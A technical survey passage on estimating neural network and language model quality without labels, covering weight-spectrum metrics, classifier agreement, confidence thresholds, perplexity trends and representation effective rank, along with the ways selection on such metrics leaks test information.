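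As a rough calculation, suppose thirty networks have an average population accuracy of 95%, with a standard deviation of one point. The best is on average about 2.0 points above the mean. An R² of 0.167 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, so choosing by alpha would gain only 0.8 points. Choosing by the score on 10,000 test images would gain almost the full 2.0 points and inflate the winner's score by about 0.1 points. A developer who switched to alpha would therefore lose more than a point of real accuracy to remove a tenth of a point of inflation. Choosing on 5,000 separate validation images would also gain nearly 2.0 points, without inflating the test score.

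### An explanation through marginal likelihood

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical account of the link between spectra and quality. It uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over all possible parameter values, with each value weighted by how plausible it was beforehand.

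Coin tosses show how this penalises needless flexibility. One model assumes that a coin is fair, and another treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads has a probability of 0.00098 under the fair-coin model. The flexible model gives the same probability when its probability of heads is one half, but most other values fit the tosses badly, so its average is 0.00036. For a particular sequence with nine heads, the flexible model's average is 0.0091, which is higher than the fair-coin model's 0.00098.

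Calculating a marginal likelihood normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by dividing a network into its final layer and everything before it, which turns an input into a list of features. They average over possible final-layer weights and assume that the real network fits its training targets exactly, using the smallest final-layer weights that can do so. Under these assumptions, the final-layer weights W contain all the information needed to compare networks trained on the same data. The result is the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For a network with m outputs, leaving out terms that are the same for every network, it is

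F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/λ).

Here Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, det is their product, and λ is a setting that describes how small one expected the weights to be. Lower values of F should mean better networks. If one picks the λ that minimises F, the formula reduces to a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The logarithm is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal. For the eigenvalues 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 1.69 and the geometric mean is 1, which adds 0.26 to the constant.

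Wilson and colleagues modelled trained spectra with a family of heavy-tailed curves and found an optimal heaviness, so a heavier tail does not always mean a better score under the formula. They also found that the spectrum of a purely random matrix has the lowest possible free energy, but argue that trained networks cannot reach this minimum because random weights do not fit a complicated training set.

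To test the metric, they computed it for the image classifiers in torchvision, a public library of pretrained networks, and compared it with WeightWatcher's metrics. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with test accuracy, where −1 is ideal.

| Networks | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Average alpha | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 | −0.89 |
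| Current networks without dropout, excluding transformers | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Current networks with dropout | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.66 |

Free energy works on most current networks, but not on those that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer. It also fails on vision transformers, as do WeightWatcher's metrics. The correlation of −0.71 excludes both groups of networks.

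The change in weighted alpha is more troubling for tuning. It ranked the older ResNets perfectly, but its correlation with accuracy on the current ones is only −0.20. Across all current networks without dropout or transformers, choosing the network with the lowest weighted alpha would tend to give a worse one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since optimised the weights so finely that they are in some sense over-regularised. If so, the metric failed because training recipes improved, which is what tuning is meant to achieve.

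For language models, the correlations were −0.66 among six Pythia models and −0.77 among six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each series, unrelated rankings would produce correlations at least this strong in the expected direction about 9% and 5% of the time, respectively. Larger models in such a series also usually score higher, so size could also predict their scores.

Wilson and colleagues got their highest correlations by following single networks through training. They set λ from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR images, free energy then closely tracked the rise and fall of the test error, and the error was lowest when the spectrum reached its predicted optimal heaviness. The predicted optimum falls at the lowest-error epoch because of how they chose λ, since their formulas place the optimum wherever λ matches the current weights. When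 they recalculated λ at each epoch, which needs no labels, the correlation for image classifiers became very poor. They list finding λ in advance as future work. Until someone solves this, developers need the test labels before they can use free energy to decide when to stop training an image classifier.

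## Estimating a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs

Weights alone are a poor guide to which of several tuned networks is best. But a developer often has unlabelled inputs, such as unsorted photographs, and can run every candidate on them. The pattern of predictions can indicate how accurate the networks are, even though the developer has no labels to check each prediction against.

### Error rates from agreement

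The oldest idea is to compare classifiers with one another. Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes and have error rates e₁ and e₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂, which rearranges to

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a − 1.

This is one equation with two unknowns. A third classifier adds one unknown but two equations, so three classifiers are enough to work out all the error rates. If every pair agrees on 82% of inputs, then (1 − 2e)² = 0.64, and each classifier errs on 10%. The method also works when the classifiers differ in accuracy. For example, agreement rates of 86%, 77% and 74% imply error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

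The equations also have a second solution, because three classifiers that are wrong 90% of the time would agree just as often. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, resolve this by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance. They trace this line of work to a statistical model Dawid and Skene published in 1979, and note that medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a gold standard.

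*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses covariances instead of agreement rates. The covariance of two classifiers' predictions is also a product of one number for each classifier, so a similar calculation separates these numbers. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) argues that agreement rates discard information. Three binary classifiers can produce eight patterns of votes, and their agreement rates alone are not enough to recover, for example, each classifier's accuracy on each class.

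### Errors that classifiers share

Classifiers rarely make independent errors, because some inputs, such as blurred photographs, are hard for all of them. If two classifiers are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of the inputs, their agreement rate is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂. If each has an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of inputs. If both are instead wrong on 5%, they agree on 90% of inputs, and the formula for independent errors gives an error rate of 5.3%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every input, and that formula gives an error rate of zero.

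Similar predictions therefore make the error estimate too low, although they help to protect a reused test set. Mania and colleagues compared ImageNet models that agreed on 85% of inputs. If two-class models with an error rate of about 25% agreed that often, the formula would put their error rate at about 8%.

Some methods relax the assumption of independence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) estimated accuracies to within a few percent of the true values on two real data sets. The 2017 paper with the same main title adds logical constraints. For example, if one classifier labels a phrase as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one is wrong. Such contradictions can expose errors even when all the classifiers for one category agree, but most benchmarks have no such constraints.

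### Two training runs of one network

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a simpler relationship for deep networks. They trained the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two runs disagreed on unlabelled test images. If both runs have an error rate of e, the disagreement rate could be anywhere between 0 and 2e, but in practice it was close to e.

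For two-class problems, the disagreement rate of two equally accurate runs is 2e − 2e₁₂, which equals e exactly when each run shares half of its errors with the other. Three runs that agree pairwise on 82% of inputs could each have an error rate of 18% if every pair shares half of its errors, or 10% if their errors are independent.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals the test error, on average over runs, if the runs are collectively well calibrated. Suppose that 80% of all possible runs label each image in a group as a cat and the other 20% label it as a dog. The runs are calibrated on this group if 80% of the images really are cats and 20% are dogs. Two random runs then disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A single run is wrong, on average, on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its expected error rate is 0.8 × 0.2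 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. If the two rates are equal in every such group, they are equal over the whole data set.

The experiments used ResNet-18 variants on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and photographs of house numbers. When the runs differed only in their starting weights or the order of the data, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with different starting weights had an average disagreement of 30.7% and an error of 33.7%. Training the two runs on separate data reduced the gap between disagreement and error from 3.0 percentage points to about 1.3, but left each run with only half of the available examples.

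A constant error of three points would not change which candidate is chosen, so the ranking matters more for tuning. When networks trained with and without data augmentation (distorted copies of the training images) were pooled, Kendall's τ between disagreement and test error was generally above 0.85. Within either group it was around 0.6, so about one pair in five was in the wrong order. That is still better than most results for weight metrics, but measuring disagreement requires training every candidate twice. A developer who optimised for agreement could also end up with networks that consistently make the same mistakes.

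Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theory is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with those labels can calculate the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data come from the same source as the training data.

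Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened on images where the networks disagreed more, even within the official test set, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical relationship seems more reliable than the explanation for it. The theoretical limit on the gap is also loose. For runs that differed only in data order, it allowed a gap of ten points, but the actual gap was 3.3.

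### A threshold on confidence

A classifier usually assigns a probability to each class, and the highest is called its confidence. A perfectly calibrated network's average confidence would equal its accuracy, but deep networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), a method that uses confidence only to sort the inputs.

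1. Run the network on labelled validation data from the original source, and calculate its error rate.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of validation inputs with lower confidence equals this error rate.
3. Run the network on the new, unlabelled inputs. The share with confidence below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a network misclassifies 700 of 10,000 validation images. The method chooses a confidence threshold that exactly 700 of these images fall below. If 15% of the new images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The estimate is correct if the number of new images below the threshold equals the number of errors, even if they are not the same images. The version that usually worked best measures confidence by how concentrated all the predicted probabilities are, rather than by the highest one.

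The table shows the average absolute error of the estimates in percentage points. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet classes into 26 broader ones, so the new pictures can show kinds of object absent from training.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two runs | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
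| ImageNet, artificially corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds of object | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but was still off by 18 points on unfamiliar kinds of object. Without labels for the new data, a user cannot tell from the estimate which row applies.

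The method addresses distribution shift but does little about leakage. If the new images come from the same source as the validation images, about the same share will fall below the threshold, and ATC will return roughly the validation accuracy. If the developer used the validation set to choose among thirty networks, and the chosen one scored highest partly by luck, the threshold will be too low and the estimated accuracy too high. Garg and colleagues also tested how well ATC tracks one network's accuracy across many data sets, whereas tuning requires comparing many networks on one data set.

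### Agreement on the line

A straight line like those Recht and colleagues found between old and new accuracies can be used to predict a network's new accuracy from its old one, but fitting the line requires labels for the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for these labels. When accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks do too, and the two lines are nearly the same. The agreement line can be fitted without labels and used in place of the accuracy line. The simpler version of the method has three steps.

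1. For every pair of networks, calculate the agreement rate on the original validation inputs and on the new inputs.
2. Convert the rates to the scale on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, and fit a line.
3. Put each network's labelled validation accuracy into the equation of this line to predict its accuracy on the new data.

For the second CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line was y = 0.857x − 0.205 and the accuracy line was y = 0.842x − 0.216. A network with 95% accuracy on the original images has x = 1.645, so the agreement line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new images. The accuracy line, which can't be fitted without labels for the new images, predicts 87.9%.

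A second version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with those of ATC and plain disagreement. The second column shows how well the agreement rates fit a line.

| New data | R² of agreement line | Agreement line | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
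| Second ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife camera traps | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The large errors occurred where the agreement rates did not fit a line, which a user can see without new labels. ATC has no equivalent check. But a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On another replacement for the CIFAR-10 test set, both lines fitted almost perfectly but had different slopes, and the average error was 3.9 points. Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match, and the match held for neural networks but not for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers or other older methods.

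The method can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of dozens of separately trained networks. When Baek and colleagues tried this, its average error was 2.2 points on the second CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points on the second ImageNet test set.

The method requires labelled validation data from the original source, and any inflation in the validation scores carries over to its predictions. If selection raised the score in the example from 95.0% to 95.5%, the prediction for the new images would rise by 0.8 points. The line adds little when choosing between networks because, as Baek and colleagues point out, when the accuracies lie on a line the developer can pick the network with the highest accuracy on the original source. Agreement then only confirms that an ordinary labelled validation set is good enough for making the choice.

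### Evaluators trained on other models

A newer approach trains a separate model to predict accuracy. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present one called MetaEvaluator in *Learning to Evaluate*. They ran a pool of reference models on many labelled data sets that differed from the models' training data in known ways. For each model and data set, they used three distances to measure how far the model's internal representations of the new inputs had moved from those of its training inputs. A small neural network learned to predict accuracy from these distances and a short list of numbers that describes the model being evaluated. For a new model, only this list has to be fitted, which takes a minute or two.

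On five unfamiliar image classifiers, the predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, compared with 17.5 for ATC. The error was 3.7 points on five models that translate questions into database queries, and 4.7 points on a group of language models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for which the evaluator had access only to the text of the answers. ATC's errors here are several times larger than Garg and colleagues and Baek and colleagues reported for most of their data sets, so the advantage probably depends on the kinds of shift tested.

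Although the evaluator can assess a data set without labels, it requires many labels for other data sets. Pham and colleagues generated 3.4 million database questions and 2.5 million images with known answers. They used these examples to train the evaluator and to fit the list of numbers for each new model. An error of nearly four points is also too large for choosing between networks that differ by a few tenths of a point.

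### Ranking chest X-ray models

A hospital that wants to use a public model may only need to know which candidate is best. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) ranked six models on detecting pneumonia in X-rays from a new institution, using a score that measures how cleanly a model separates sick from healthy patients.

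1. Sort the unlabelled X-rays by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia, and divide them into groups.
2. Pretend that everyone in one group is healthy. Train a simple classifier to tell these X-rays from labelled pneumonia cases at the original hospital, and test it on other labelled X-rays from there.
3. Pretend instead that everyone in the group has pneumonia, and repeat the procedure with labelled healthy patients.
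4. Compare the two results. If nearly everyone in the group is healthy, the first classifier will work much better than the second. If the group is mixed, they will do about equally well.
5. Combine the differences across all groups into one score. A higher score should indicate a better model.

Larrea and colleagues tried three hospital data sets as the original source. When they used the source labels to train a small additional network on each model's output, the label-free score had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the true order for all three sources. With six models, this means two models adjacent in the ranking were swapped. Ranking the models by performance on held-out source labels gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. Without the additional training, the label-free score did worse than this ranking on two of the three sources.

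The label-free score most clearly outperformed the ordinary score when few held-out source labels were available. With 100 held-out X-rays from one source, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the ordinary score. But Larrea and colleagues reduced only the held-out set and kept the full labelled training set, which had several thousand X-rays for this source. A hospital with 100 labelled X-rays in total would not have that training data. They also matched the share of pneumonia cases in the new data to the source, which needs labels, although they say the method does not require this step. The study covers one disease, one new institution and six models, including a general-purpose model that unsurprisingly came last.

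### Why every method needs an assumption

None of these methods can work for every kind of shift, because two worlds can have the same inputs and predictions but different labels. Suppose that half of the patients at one hospital have a certain infection. Fever occurs in 90% of the infected patients and 30% of the others. A classifier that diagnoses the infection whenever there is a fever is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, 78% of patients have a fever, and nobody knows who is infected. There are at least two possible explanations:

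- Fever may mean the same as before, so that 75% of patients with a fever and 12.5% of those without one are infected. The classifier's accuracy is then about 78%.
- The infection may cause fever as often as before but be more common, affecting 80% of patients. The classifier's accuracy is then 86%.

The second hospital's records look the same in both cases. Any method that uses only these records and the first hospital's labels must return the same estimate for both, so it is wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on the new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each label for every input. Estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

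More unlabelled data would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return several plausible labels when they are unsure. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, a rule that has to be reliable in two cases it cannot tell apart must return needlessly long lists of labels in one of them. The paper stresses that this does not rule out guarantees when something is known about how the old and new data are related.

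A correction based on a wrong assumption can be worse than no correction. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. If recorded listening falls, customers may really be losing interest, or a database fault may have replaced some of their activity with zeros. The importance weighting estimator assumes the first explanation, and the optimal transport estimator assumes the second. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departures the model identifies with the share of its predicted departures that are correct.

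| True cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well only when its own assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either estimator.

The problem is less severe for a developer who tunes and tests a network on data from the same source, because the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. But that developer also has labelled data from the source and can set some aside. Even after a shift, a small labelled sample often estimates accuracy about as well as label-free methods do. For a model with 80% accuracy, about 70 randomly chosen labelled examples give an estimate with an average error of 3.8 points, the same as MetaEvaluator's on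 image classifiers. With 400 examples, the average error is 1.6 points, whatever caused the shift.

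## Scoring language models and learned representations without labels

Language models are easier to score without human labels than classifiers are, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. The model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer then looks up the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the passage.

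### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I" and gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each after seeing the words before it. The developer takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

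(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

This average is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, which is 4 here. A model that split its probability evenly between four tokens, including the correct one, at every step would have the same perplexity. Lower values are better for both measures.

Both values also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into two tokens, and the model gives the whole word the same probability of 1/8. Its predictions are as good as the first model's, but the same total loss is divided by four tokens instead of three, so the average falls to 1.04 and the perplexity to 2.8. Bits per byte avoids this problem. The developer adds up the logarithms in base 2 and divides by the length of the text in bytes, where an English letter or space is one byte. For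 both models, the total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits for the 22 bytes after "I", or 0.27 bits per byte.

Held-out text is still a test set, even though it needs no labels. If a developer keeps the model with the lowest loss on it out of thirty, some of that model's lead is luck, just as with accuracy. Public text can also end up in the training data. New text prevents this, so in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov scored models only on text written after their training data ended. But new text protects against selection only until developers start choosing models by it. Private text stays out of other companies' training data, but its owner can still use it repeatedly to choose models.

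A model's perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object that developers usually report a single perplexity for a mixture of many kinds of writing, although a good result on one kind may not carry over to another. Their benchmark measures perplexity separately on 546 domains.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The paper reports the loss OpenAI measured for its base models on held-out code from its own codebase. Base models have been through pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) but not the later stages of training.

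overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model when it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. That forecast extrapolates from one company's models, and the later stages of training also differed between the older and newer models.

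METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed how quickly the loss had fallen (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). It fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Cotra and Denain note that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

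The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from about a dozen models, and the position of the bend was fitted to those same models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

A new tokenizer may also have exaggerated the acceleration. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer split the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the later decline look faster.

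Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The steep decline would then reflect catching up. gw does not claim to know this is true, but faults METR for leaving this possibility out of the report. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the decline came from bigger training runs.

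Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI has not released the code it used as evaluation data. They also cannot tell how often OpenAI's researchers have consulted these scores. overfeed.news calls the code the company's "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that the researchers use it regularly when deciding how to train the next model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out data is small.

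We can make a rough estimate of the effect of selection. If the code has 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.005. The best of thirty equally good models would then appear about 0.01 better than it is, which equals about five months of progress at the old rate but only three weeks at the new one. Tokens from the same file are not independent, which would increase the standard error, but similar models have high losses on the same tokens, which would reduce the apparent gain from selection. Selection could therefore make comparisons between neighbouring models less reliable, but it could hardly account for the whole decline since February.

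Anthropic, a competitor, responded by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their values cannot be compared directly.

### From lower loss to better performance

Text prediction is a useful measure of quality only if models that predict text better also do better at other tasks. Du (2024) tested this on 12 data sets covering different tasks and languages. Pretraining loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, however, lowering the loss did not raise performance above random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

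Comparing models is harder when their training data differ. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they compared the resulting models on ten benchmarks with known answers instead of by loss on a fixed text, although the benchmarks gave noisier results.

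The same objection applies to OpenAI's record, because newer models may have trained on a larger share of code. Ivanov's results suggest that this matters less than one might expect. He computed the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other sources, correcting for their different tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main finding changed little with the set he used.

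Ivanov measured how much reasoning models have improved in ways that loss does not capture. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, using only its base model's loss and its own release date. These two variables accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) would have occurred even if loss had stayed the same. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

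Most of this hidden progress probably comes from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, although they are almost three years apart. Models became much more capable over that period, partly because they learned to reason in writing before answering. OpenAI says that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

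The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in trend. In a research note from December 2026, METR staff suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes, so scores could have risen steadily while loss stayed nearly flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

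Pretraining loss works best for tuning when a developer compares pretraining settings and keeps the data, tokenizer and later training the same. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It cannot help a developer choose between two reinforcement learning methods applied to the same base model, because the pretraining loss is the same for both.

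### Effective rank for image representations

Many image networks also learn without labels, but their training loss is less informative. A common method makes two distorted copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to turn both into nearly the same list of numbers, called a representation. A network could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same representation, which would be useless. Developers usually check for such failures with a linear probe, which requires labels because it is a linear classifier trained on the representations of labelled pictures.

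In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) propose a label-free check similar to the spectral analysis of weight matrices, but applied to the network's outputs.

1. Run the network on several thousand unlabelled pictures and stack the representations into a matrix, with one row per picture.
2. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the representations extend in each direction.
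3. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Compute the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

If four directions have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6. The effective rank would be 4 if the shares were equal and 1 if a single direction had all the weight. A higher effective rank should be better, because a linear classifier can separate classes only along directions in which the representations vary.

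Garrido and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to test whether effective rank could replace labels in choosing hyperparameters. They report that the networks it picked performed almost as well as those picked with labels. Their study tests tuning more directly than most of the evidence for weight metrics does, but it covers only one family of training methods. Effective rank is also useful only for ranking networks, since a value of 2.6 does not measure what share of pictures a classifier would label correctly.

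A high effective rank does not guarantee a good representation. A network that outputs random numbers gets nearly the highest possible value because it spreads them evenly over all directions. Comparing the effective ranks of representations of different lengths is also misleading, because a representation with 2,048 numbers can reach a much higher effective rank than one with 512.

*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tries to count only the directions that carry information about the pictures. It makes several distorted copies of each picture and treats them as one class. For each direction, it computes the ratio of the representations' variation between pictures to their variation between copies of the same picture. It then computes the effective rank of these ratios.

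Suppose a representation has three independent directions. The first two mostly reflect what is in the picture, and the third mostly reflects how the program cropped it.

| Direction | Variance between pictures | Variance between copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 |

The total variances are 5, 5 and 4.1, so RankMe gives an effective rank of about 3.0 and counts the third direction almost fully. LiDAR gives about 2.0. Thilak and colleagues report that LiDAR predicted the best hyperparameters significantly better than plain effective rank did.

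LiDAR avoids human labels, but it depends on the developer's choice of distortions. If the distortions change the colours in every copy of an image, LiDAR treats colour as noise. That may be right for telling cars from trucks, but a network that ignores colour would do badly at identifying flowers, and LiDAR could still score it above one that uses colour.

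## What happens when a label-free metric is used for selection

A developer can pick the network with the best label-free score without looking at test labels, but somebody looked at them earlier to decide which score to trust. The score can also improve without the network becoming more accurate, especially once developers optimise it.

### How test labels return through the metric

Researchers trust a label-free metric because it agreed with test accuracy on networks whose accuracy they knew. If they try several metrics and keep the one that agreed best, they are using test labels to select a metric, just as they might use them to select a network. The chosen metric's agreement is partly due to luck, so it will tend to be lower on the next collection of networks.

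In a small collection, luck alone can produce a perfect ranking. A metric unrelated to accuracy has a 1 in 120 chance of putting five networks in exactly the right order, and the same chance of putting them in exactly the reverse order. If researchers accept either order because they can decide afterwards whether high or low values are good, 40 independent worthless metrics have a 49% chance of producing at least one perfect ranking. With 19 networks, the best of the 40 would reach a Kendall's τ of only about 0.4 in either direction. Weighted alpha's −0.89 on 19 ResNets is therefore too strong to be a lucky pick, but the perfect scores on series of four or five networks are weak evidence. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020) cites the same warning, that judging measures on few models can mislead, from the large comparison of more than 40 measures on over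 10,000 networks.

The best metric also changes from one series to the next. Martin and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in test error each metric accounted for (R²). One of their metrics, the α-Shatten norm, was new. It is the sum of the eigenvalues, each raised to the power α.

| Series | Networks | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha | α-Shatten norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
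| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The spectral norm does better on two series and weighted alpha on the other two. Someone with a new series would need its test accuracies to know which metric to use.

Researchers also decide how to average over layers, where to start the power-law fit and which networks to include, and each decision is another chance to fit the known accuracies. Combining metrics gives them more ways to fit those accuracies. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* looks for metrics that predict well when combined. With only five networks, a weighted sum of four metrics plus a constant can almost always reproduce the accuracies exactly, even if the metrics are meaningless.

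Unlike ordinary leakage, this reuse of labels leaves the chosen network's test score almost unbiased. Choosing one of 40 metrics reveals only about five bits about the test data, and a developer who then applies the metric to new networks learns nothing more from the labels. But the reuse makes the metric look better than it is, so the network chosen with it is worse than the developer expected.

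### What a clean validation needs

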